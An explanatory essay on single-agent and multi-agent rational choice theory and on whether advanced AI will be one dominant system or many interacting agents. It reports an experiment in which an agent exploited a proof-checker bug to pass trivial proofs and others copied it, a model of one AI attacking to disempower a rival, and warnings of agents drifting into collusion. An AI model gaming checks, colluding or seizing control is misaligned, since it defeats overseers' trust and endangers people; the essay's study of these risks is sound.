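# Why advanced AI needs a theory of many rational agents: interacting machines, cooperation and mutual destruction

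## What does the theory of a single rational agent leave out?

Rational choice theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, government or computer program, should act given what it believes and wants. In its classical form, the theory concerns one agent in a world that it can influence but that has no aims of its own. Much theoretical work on artificial intelligence likewise treats an ideal AI system as a program that picks the action with the best expected result. Game theory covers cases where several agents choose and each one's result depends on what all of them do. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that advanced AI calls for game theory, and for new work on its foundations, because AI systems will interact more and more often and differ in some ways from the agents that game theorists usually study.

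### One agent and its environment

The core of the classical theory is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, if the agent does A) × U(o)

The rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which is worth 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (worth 0) and stays dry and unburdened if it does not (worth 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should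 take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank them the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

Philosophers dispute parts of this theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. It still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the choice of means to given ends. An agent living alone would face all four challenges, so they are separate from the difficulty of dealing with other agents.

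The walker chooses once, but a program that steers a robot or trades shares chooses repeatedly, and each choice changes what it faces next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes this as a loop. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment (everything outside the agent that responds to its actions) returns a perception made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule that fixes its next action after every possible history of actions and perceptions. The best policy is the one with the largest expected sum of rewards over the agent's lifetime. If the agent already knows how the environment responds, and if actions, perceptions and cycles are finite in number, it can in principle check every policy and keep the best. Hutter notes that assuming a fully known environment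 is unrealistic and makes the problem trivial.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, does without that assumption, and it is the fullest mathematical picture of a single rational agent in an unknown world. The idea is to treat the unknown world as an unknown program. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its perceptions and discards those whose output conflicts with what has happened so far. Each survivor gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line, which splits more readably into two:

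aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The present cycle is k and the last is m, while a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. U is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The brackets after "max" and "Σ" show what the agent chooses or averages over. W is the sum of the weights of all programs that would output exactly the given observations and rewards in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ, so it measures how plausible that sequence of events is. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The agent works through the alternating sums and maxima backwards from the last cycle. At each cycle it averages over what the environment may return and then chooses the best action, until only the present action is left to choose.

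The weights favor simple explanations. A 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one, but AIXI keeps the longer program until the evidence contradicts it. AIXI learns only by discarding programs that are inconsistent with the history.

No computer can run AIXI, though a program with unlimited time could converge on its choices. Programmers have built approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. He also claims that AIXI is optimal in several senses. One is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He concedes that some of the notions of optimality in use are weaker than one would like.

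Other agents do not appear in AIXI's formula. If they exist, they are part of the environment, and AIXI models them as it models everything else there, with programs that might explain its perceptions. Hutter includes how one AIXI would deal with another in a list of social questions, many of which he calls essentially unexplored. His earlier account hints at the difficulty. In it, the agent and the environment are both programs that read each other's output, and their definitions are symmetrical except that only the agent receives reward. Hutter chose this deliberately, on the grounds that humans will be the environment and will want to decide what counts as good. That reason no longer applies if the environment is replaced by a second reward-seeking agent, because each agent is then the environment that the other is trying to steer.

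### Why several maximisers do not make a maximum problem

The classic argument that this changes the nature of the problem, and doesn't just make it harder, comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which brought game theory into economics. It starts with Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, looking for the use of his goods that will best satisfy his wants. He controls every variable that affects the result, except for things like the weather. Since the weather follows fixed statistical laws, he can assign it probabilities and maximise his expected satisfaction, as the walker did with the rain. His problem may take a lot of work to solve, but it is still an ordinary maximum problem, with one quantity to maximise and one person making the decisions.

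A participant in a market also wants the best result he can get, but his result depends on what other people do. He controls only some of the variables in the function he is trying to maximise. Other people control the rest, and each of them is maximising a different function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" and add that classical mathematics does not deal with it anywhere.

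A common goal, such as the greatest good of the greatest number, does not restore a single maximum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argue that this slogan, taken literally, contradicts itself because it demands the maximum of several functions at once, and these functions generally peak in different places. A weighted average of the functions would have a maximum, but somebody would have to set the weights, and each participant is pursuing his own result rather than the average.

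Von Neumann and Morgenstern also reject treating the other participants as Crusoe treats the weather, by assigning probabilities to their actions. The others follow rational principles too, and what each participant does depends on what he expects the others to do. A method that leaves out their reasoning therefore leaves out part of what determines the outcome.

The reply about conflicting interests is the stronger of the two. It is a mathematical fact that such interests have no common maximum, and a four-cell table can show it. The objection to probabilities is more open to challenge, because an agent can assign probabilities to its rivals' choices, and AIXI does so by construction. The difficulty is whether those probabilities can be accurate when the rivals are also predicting the agent's choices.

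The same chapter distinguishes two ways a problem can grow. More kinds of goods only make Crusoe's calculation longer, but a second person on the island changes the kind of problem he faces, and a third changes it again. The problem might become simpler when the number of participants is very large. Physicists find a gas of some 10²⁵ particles far easier to describe than a solar system with nine major bodies, and in a huge market each trader's influence could become so small that everyone can take prices as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern share this hope but say that nobody had proved it. Many participants can combine into a few large coalitions, and then the important exchanges are again between a few parties.

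### Two games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. A complete description of a game lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff (the utility) each player gets from every combination of strategies. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do.

If there is no common maximum to look for, something else has to count as a solution. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proposed a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Giocoli (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium*, states the condition for a set of strategies ŝ as follows: for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ open to that player,

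uᵢ(ŝ) ≥ uᵢ(ŝ with player i's own strategy changed to sᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Nobody can gain by changing alone. Nash, then a doctoral student of twenty-one, needed about a page to prove that at least one such equilibrium exists whenever the players have finitely many strategies and may also choose among them at random. His proof takes the rule that leads from any set of strategies to the best responses against it, and uses a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani to show that some set of strategies must be among the best responses to itself.

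The definition covers only what one player could gain by changing strategy alone. It does not guarantee that the players will like the outcome, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell below gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row, then that of the player who chooses the column.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

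If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, and since the game is symmetrical, the same holds for the column player. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

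Moving from the equilibrium to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The concept is useful because it does not require comparing one agent's utility with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if utilities record only each agent's own preferences, there is no clear way to say that one agent's 3 equals another's 3.

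The name of the game comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners freedom for testifying against the other. The same game can arise between players who are not selfish in the everyday sense. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with 10,000 dollars each. Both value fighting global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of value, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the fund that cleans its streets gets 50,000. The payoffs are in the same order as in the table, so the result is the same. Both funds clean their streets, though both would have preferred that they both give to the climate. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if all cooperated,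 is called a social dilemma.

In the second game, which looks similar but works differently, two parties can each stay peaceful or strike. If both stay peaceful, each gets 3. If only one strikes, the striker gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both strike, each gets 1.

| | Peace | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Strike | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other side stays peaceful, a player gets 3 for staying peaceful and 2 for striking, so mutual peace is a Nash equilibrium. If the other side strikes, the player gets 0 for staying peaceful and 1 for striking, so a mutual strike is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses peace with probability one half, and both actions have an expected payoff of 1.5. This equilibrium is unstable because the slightest change in what a player expects the other to do makes one action strictly better. The game therefore has two stable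 outcomes, and both players prefer mutual peace.

Game theorists call this type a Stag Hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A player who is certain that the other won't strike does best by not striking either, so only the fear of a strike gives anyone a reason to strike. This differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first table, where a player does best by defecting even when certain that the other will cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) reports that some critics think the Stag Hunt is the better model of cooperation in general, because in a true Prisoner's Dilemma the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium and the "problem" of reaching it would be insoluble.

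Nash had already observed that a game's equilibria can give the players different payoffs. He noted one exception, two-player games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, such as chess. Every equilibrium of such a game has the same value, so a program that plays chess perfectly doesn't need to work out which equilibrium its opponent is playing. Success at these games is therefore weak evidence of competence at games like the two above.

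### What repetition can repair

Many game theorists explain everyday cooperation by pointing out that people meet again. Whether repetition supports cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game will end. If they know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly a hundred times, both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Knowing this, they also defect in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds.

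Analysing an open-ended game requires a way to weigh future payoffs against present ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for every round a player must wait for it. It can also stand for the probability that there will be another round, and the mathematics is almost the same.

Now consider the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has defected, and after any defection defect for ever. If both players adopt it in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each receives 3 in every round, which is worth

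3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects instead gets 4 at once. From the next round on the other player defects, so the best the defector can do is to defect as well, for 1 per round:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5, while at δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 4.25. The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither can gain by switching back alone.

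A threshold of one third is low. If the game continues after each round with a probability of one third, it lasts one and a half rounds on average. But the threshold depends on the payoffs, and it would rise to one half if the reward for betraying a cooperator were 5 instead of 4.

Repetition also changes the kind of game. Take δ = 0.5 and let each player choose, once and for all, between grim trigger and permanent defection. The discounted totals are these:

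| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the game of peace and strike, and there are again two stable outcomes. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but repetition adds a second one that is far better for both players.

When all possible strategies are allowed, there are many more equilibria. According to the folk theorem, which is actually a family of theorems, patient players can sustain in equilibrium roughly any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so any feasible payoffs above 1 for both players can be sustained. Permanent cooperation qualifies, and so does an arrangement in which one player defects every second round while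 the other keeps cooperating. The exploiter then averages 3.5 and the victim 1.5, and the victim has no better option if the penalty for resisting is permanent mutual defection. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* therefore denies that infinite repetition resolves the dilemma satisfactorily.

Threats can destroy the cooperation they are meant to protect. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* describes players who each demand a different division of the gains and back it with a grim trigger, a threat to defect forever if the demand isn't met. Because their demands are incompatible, they end up defecting against each other forever. The folk theorem does not address equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium players will or should reach.

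Mistakes do similar damage. Under grim trigger, a single slip or misread move ends cooperation permanently. Tit for tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, is milder. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But if two such players err with a small fixed probability, they also copy each other's errors, and over a long game their average payoff falls to that of two players who choose at random, which is 2 instead of 3 in the table above. It helps if players sometimes forgive a defection by cooperating anyway. A formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from work by Per Molander gives the highest rate of forgiveness that does not invite exploitation. For these payoffs, a player would forgive each defection with probability two-thirds.

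Cooperation among larger groups can be brittle in another way. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which players on a social network hear about defections from their neighbours and punish the culprit, and this news strengthens the incentive to cooperate. But when the model's parameters gradually worsened, the largest group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from all the players to none.

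All these results assume that there will be a next round. Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example of a game without one. The same problem arises wherever a first strike can eliminate the opponent, because no one is then left to carry out the punishment.

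## Will advanced AI consist of many interacting agents?

The theory of a single rational agent might be enough if one AI system came to control everything, whether by eliminating every opponent in a first strike or by gentler means. The case for extending the theory to many agents therefore depends partly on a forecast of whether one system will dominate or many will have to deal with one another.

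### The case for a single dominant system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for the first possibility, a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. He points out that people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. This is weak support, since none of those steps produced an authority over everyone. His more specific argument is that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up.

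Such a lead might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better systems, which speed it up further. If progress keeps getting faster as the systems improve, a small head start can grow into a very large gap. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on development beyond human-level AI, take this possibility seriously but say that nobody yet understands the dynamics well enough to predict whether the process would accelerate rapidly or stall. Building chip factories and running physical experiments could slow it, since both take time however clever the researcher is. Developers also need ways to tell whether a system that surpasses them has improved.

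How large would the lead have to be? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer with a simple model of two AIs. The one that starts first prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the other, which meanwhile prepares a defence. Both need the same time T to become capable of either. The second AI starts later by a lag L, the attack takes time A to prepare, and the defence takes time D. The attack comes first, leaving one AI in control, if

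T + A < T + L + D, which simplifies to A < L + D

The development time T cancels out, so slow development doesn't protect the second AI. It must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, because it also has to make up the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to estimate the rough probability of a single winner without exact values. One AI is certain to win if either the lag L or the defence time D alone exceeds the attack time A. In their example, someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, gives those cases a combined probability of 0.92, so the chance of a single winner is at least 0.92.

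Rivals may be closer together than this example supposes. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and its scenario has two competitors one month behind the leader. If a rival is 30 days behind and needs 10 days to complete a defence, the leader wins if it can prepare its attack in under 40 days. So even a close race may not end in a draw if attacks are quick. But the model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, that a completed defence always works, and that the two AIs cannot bargain. Game theory is needed to study whether a leader would attack and whether it could make a deal instead, so even this forecast of a single survivor depends on how several agents would treat one another.

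AIs might also become one agent by agreement. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but managers may then serve their own interests instead of the owners'. Dai suggests that merging could be much more attractive for AIs than for companies, because AIs could jointly build a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

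Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed a problem. Two rational AIs may refuse to merge into a rational AI, yet agree to merge into one that violates standard decision theory. A prize that cannot be split shows how this can happen. Suppose each AI values winning the prize at 1 and losing it at 0, and the merged AI would maximise

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

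where U₁ and U₂ are the original AIs' utilities and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is above one half, the merged AI always awards the prize according to the first AI's wishes, and the second gains nothing by merging. If w is below one half, the first gains nothing. Both might accept a fair coin toss if the alternative were a costly fight, but the merged AI values the toss at exactly 0.5 and the better of the two certain outcomes at more than that. Only at w = ½ is it indifferent, and then the slightest cost of tossing the coin would put it off. The two AIs could toss the coin first and merge afterwards, provided that the loser cannot back out.

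All this assumes that AIs have utility functions to combine. A participant in the forum discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* considers it increasingly plausible that they will not have explicit ones. Even if they do, they have to negotiate the weights as separate agents before they merge.

### The case for many

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea of a runaway project in a review of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Bostrom expected a winner-take-all race that a single project would probably win decisively unless the developers had collaborated extensively beforehand. Hanson replied that a project starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to take over. He argued that better software helps people write more software outside the project as well as inside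 it. He compared Bostrom's picture to a medieval blacksmith who forges "industry" by himself and then commands the town square with it.

Parts of the review are now outdated. Hanson thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and that a general system would need thousands of separately improved modules. A few companies now train general models, and these efforts are no longer small. His question about relative speed is still a good one, because a lead doesn't give a project control if rivals can copy it. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. That looks more like Hanson's world than Bostrom's, though the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*,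 argued from historical cases that one project could win even if progress were gradual, but he later added a note saying the argument contained a big mistake.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software agents, each intelligent enough to build more intelligent ones. They may start with all sorts of goals, but computing power is limited, and the agents that want more of it tend to get more and to spread. Eventually most of the population consists of agents that aim to compete for resources and limit their hostility only where this serves their own interests. Hutter compares them to modern societies, which have mostly replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. Competition also favors intelligence, so he expects the population to converge on a "society of AIXIs", or on agents as close to AIXI, his ideal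 agent, as their computing power allows.

Hutter assumes from the start that there will be many agents, so he offers little evidence for it. He mentions a world government, a collective mind and a world with a single inhabitant as alternatives, then sets them aside. He also notes that such a society might not keep many agents, because if all of them are nearly perfect, a tiny advantage could decide who survives.

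In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue on economic grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of them general by itself. They define AGI as AI that can do any task humans routinely do. To produce a financial report, for example, a coordinating agent could have one agent find news and company filings, a second extract the figures and a third write code to analyse the trends, and then combine the results.

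Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons why general capability could come from a patchwork of AI systems. The first is that individual models have gaps in their skills. When the researchers wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take people longer than about three hours. This reason is now weaker, because models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second is that businesses won't pay for the most powerful model where a cheaper specialist is good enough, which would remain true even if one model could do everything. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork could become generally capable without anyone noticing, because developers usually test one system at a time.

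Growth in computing power also favors large numbers of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from better algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Ten years of such growth would be enough to run 10 billion copies of today's AI for each one running now. So even if individual systems stopped improving at about human level, their number could keep growing.

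A large number of agents could be organised in different ways. Genewein and colleagues describe centralised collectives, in which a coordinating agent could talk to every member directly, without the layers of management that human organisations need, and markets, in which agents follow their own incentives and prices coordinate them. Genewein and colleagues expect different arrangements to suit different situations. It is also unclear how much identical agents gain from working together beyond speed, since today's collectives often benefit more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

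### Teams, games and copies

Some AI agents already share one goal set by a single company, while others work for many different people. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI also offers personal agents, called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying 20 dollars a month. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026).

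These cases differ mathematically in their payoffs. Agents form a team if they all have the same payoff function, u. Any combination of strategies that maximizes u is then a Nash equilibrium, since no member can improve on the maximum. Because the agents all maximize the same function, they avoid the conflicting maximum problems that troubled von Neumann and Morgenstern. But a team can still coordinate badly. Suppose two agents must use the same method, and both get 3 if they choose method A, 1 if they choose method B and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. A designer can prevent this by telling both to use A, and neither has any reason to disobey.

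That remedy fails when agents serve different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. If one personal agent is looking for a cheap flat and another is letting one, a lower rent helps the first user at the second's expense. The agents are in a game with conflicting interests even if they are copies of the same model, because each is instructed to get the best terms for a different user. Two different models, however, form a team if they are really pursuing the same result. The number of agents in the strategic sense therefore depends on whose interests they pursue, not on the number of models.

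Opinions differ on how far copies of a model would cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues expect less misalignment within a collective if its members are copies of one base model. A participant in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that cooperation is trivial even with a near-copy, and expects AIs mostly to work for whichever humans created them or work most closely with them. Both can be right, because copies have similar values but may have different users, instructions and information. Copies can also predict one another unusually well, which may let them cooperate in ways that people cannot.

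Agents given the same task don't necessarily work as a team either. Genewein and colleagues report an experiment in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. Some agents apparently aimed to get proofs past the checker, and others to prove the conjectures honestly.

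A single model might also contain several agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "society of thought" debating inside every reasoning model. If these voices all contribute to one answer and share one reward, they are at most a team.

### How much multi-agent theory each outcome needs

Single-agent theory would be most useful for a singleton that was one mind with one goal and no serious opponents. But the theory would not explain how that mind came to be alone, perhaps through an attack, a merger or a long rivalry. Bostrom says that a singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. These agents would still play games with one another, under rules that the singleton could enforce.

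A system of many instances that share one goal needs more theory than a lone agent, though not the full theory of conflict. Its designers have to divide tasks among the instances and decide which ones pass information to which others, and the instances have to act on incomplete information.

If powerful AIs serve different principals or have goals of their own, all of game theory applies to them, and human safety may depend on how they interact. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AIs. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, while in a large population about a tenth will be on humanity's side. They concede that lasting conflict between the AIs could reverse this judgment, because humans might die as bystanders. The calculation also depends on each AI's values being independent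 of the others'. Copies of one model probably share its flaws, so a million of them may be as risky as one. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that even individually aligned agents can drift into collusion, and they propose institutions to restrain them.

Falling costs make a mixture of teams and games likely. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if the cost of running a given AI workload falls only fourfold a year, a job that costs 1 billion dollars today will cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 dollars in ten. Many companies, governments and individuals could then afford runs as large as the Navier–Stokes one. Each could give its agents a common goal, but those agents would still have to deal with agents working for others.

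## Can other agents be treated as part of the environment?

A world of many agents with conflicting interests does not by itself require a new theory. An agent could assign probabilities to its rivals' choices, as AIXI does, and take the action with the highest expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern objected that rivals reason too, but the formula for expected utility works with probabilities from any source.

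### The case for probabilities alone

*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) used this idea to challenge game theory. Kadane and Larkey wrote as Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's own degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in. As the philosopher Isaac Levi summarises their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a player should maximise expected utility given its own probabilities for the others' moves, and no principle of Bayesian rationality dictates what those probabilities should be. In their view, whether the other players are rational and what they want are empirical questions.

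Under this advice, a player in the game of peace and strike estimates the probability p that the other side will stay peaceful, then chooses the move with the higher expected payoff. Staying peaceful has an expected payoff of 3p and striking has one of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so peace is better whenever p is above one half. A player who puts p at 0.8 expects 2.4 from peace and 1.8 from a strike, and stays peaceful. One who puts it at 0.4 expects 1.2 from peace and 1.4 from a strike, and strikes. If these two meet, the trusting player gets 0 and the other gets 2. That outcome is not an equilibrium, since the trusting player would have done better to strike as well. Kadane and Larkey see no failure of rationality here, because both players maximised their expected payoff, even though one of them guessed wrong.

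From this point of view, many of game theory's usual distinctions seem unimportant, such as whether a game has two players or many. Whether it is played once or repeatedly matters more, presumably because repetition supplies evidence.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He objected that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information, since the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. How much this information helps predict behavior depends on the game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma it is enough, because a rational player defects whatever it believes. In the game of peace and strike it rules out neither move, because whether a rational player strikes depends on whether it fears a strike. Harsanyi was right that rationality is evidence about behavior, but that evidence is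 often compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

### Aumann's reconciliation

Five years later, Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) showed that the two sides were closer than they seemed. Aumann models the players' choices as uncertain events, just as one might model the weather. Each possible "state of the world" specifies everything that anyone might be unsure about, including what every player does. Each player knows some facts about the true state and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given those facts. Aumann also assumes a common prior, meaning that all players would assign the same probabilities to the states if they had no private information. From these assumptions he proves, in under a dozen lines, that the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium.

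To see what that is, imagine a mediator who picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player its own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For two players, this means that for every action a that the mediator might recommend, and every alternative a′,

Σ P(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

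where the sum runs over the other player's actions b, and P(a, b) is the probability that the mediator picks that pair. Aumann's example is the game of Chicken:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator never tells both players to dare, and picks each of the other three pairs of actions with probability one third. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so obeying is worth 4 on average and disobeying 3.5. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so obeying is worth 7 and disobeying 6. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 5. In the Nash equilibrium where they randomise independently, each averages only 4⅔.

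Aumann's players don't need a mediator, because their private information serves the same purpose. They don't need to choose their actions at random either, because the probabilities describe each player's uncertainty about what the others will do.

This result lets Kadane and Larkey say that players need only maximise against their own probabilities, and lets Harsanyi say that rational players end up in an equilibrium anyway. But the argument depends on the common prior, which Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls controversial. Aumann defends it by arguing that tastes are personal but probabilities should rest on information, so people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing about them.

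He also shows what can happen without it. In the following game, the numbers are what the row player wins from the column player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can secure 1 by choosing top, and the column player can limit its loss to 1 by choosing left. Suppose both ignore these safe options. The row player is two-thirds sure that the outcome will be 9 whether it picks middle or bottom, and the column player is two-thirds sure that it will be −9. Each then expects to win ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 9 = 3, more than the 2 it would expect from its safe option. Both are maximising their expected winnings, but their expectations can't both be right, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

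Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, connect what follows from common knowledge of rationality alone to a looser form of correlated equilibrium, in which each player has its own prior. Copies of one AI model might start with the same prior. Systems that rival companies train on different data have less reason to, and they would have to learn about each other from experience.

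### Learning about a learner

A rival's past behavior can mislead an agent if the rival is also learning, because the rival's behavior changes as it learns. Machine-learning researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Experience is a good guide to the weather because keeping a record of rain doesn't change the chance of it.

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor every day. They can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they block each other. Each robot counts how often the other has gone left or right and matches the more frequent choice. Robot A starts with counts of 1.5 for left and 1 for right, and robot B with 1 for left and 1.5 for right. On the first day A goes left, B goes right, and they are stuck. A's counts are now 1.5 and 2, so it switches to right, while B's are 2 and 1.5, so it switches to left. They block each other again,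 the next day both switch back, and the pattern repeats forever. Each robot correctly estimates that the other goes left about half the time, and so predicts that it will get past on about half of all days, but it never gets past.

Economists call the robots' rule fictitious play. Nachbar (1997) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that a Bayesian who cares only about the present round would follow this rule if it was sure that the other player acted with the same probabilities in every round. Neither robot acts that way, so each is certain of something false. Nachbar also describes games in which play cycles in a pattern that is obvious to an outside analyst but that the players never detect.

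A smarter robot might model how the other one reasons. If it has the other's program, it could run that program to see what the other will do. But if both programs work the same way, each starts by running the other, and neither ever halts. A robot could stop after, say, ten levels of simulation, but it would then be preparing for an opponent that simulates only nine.

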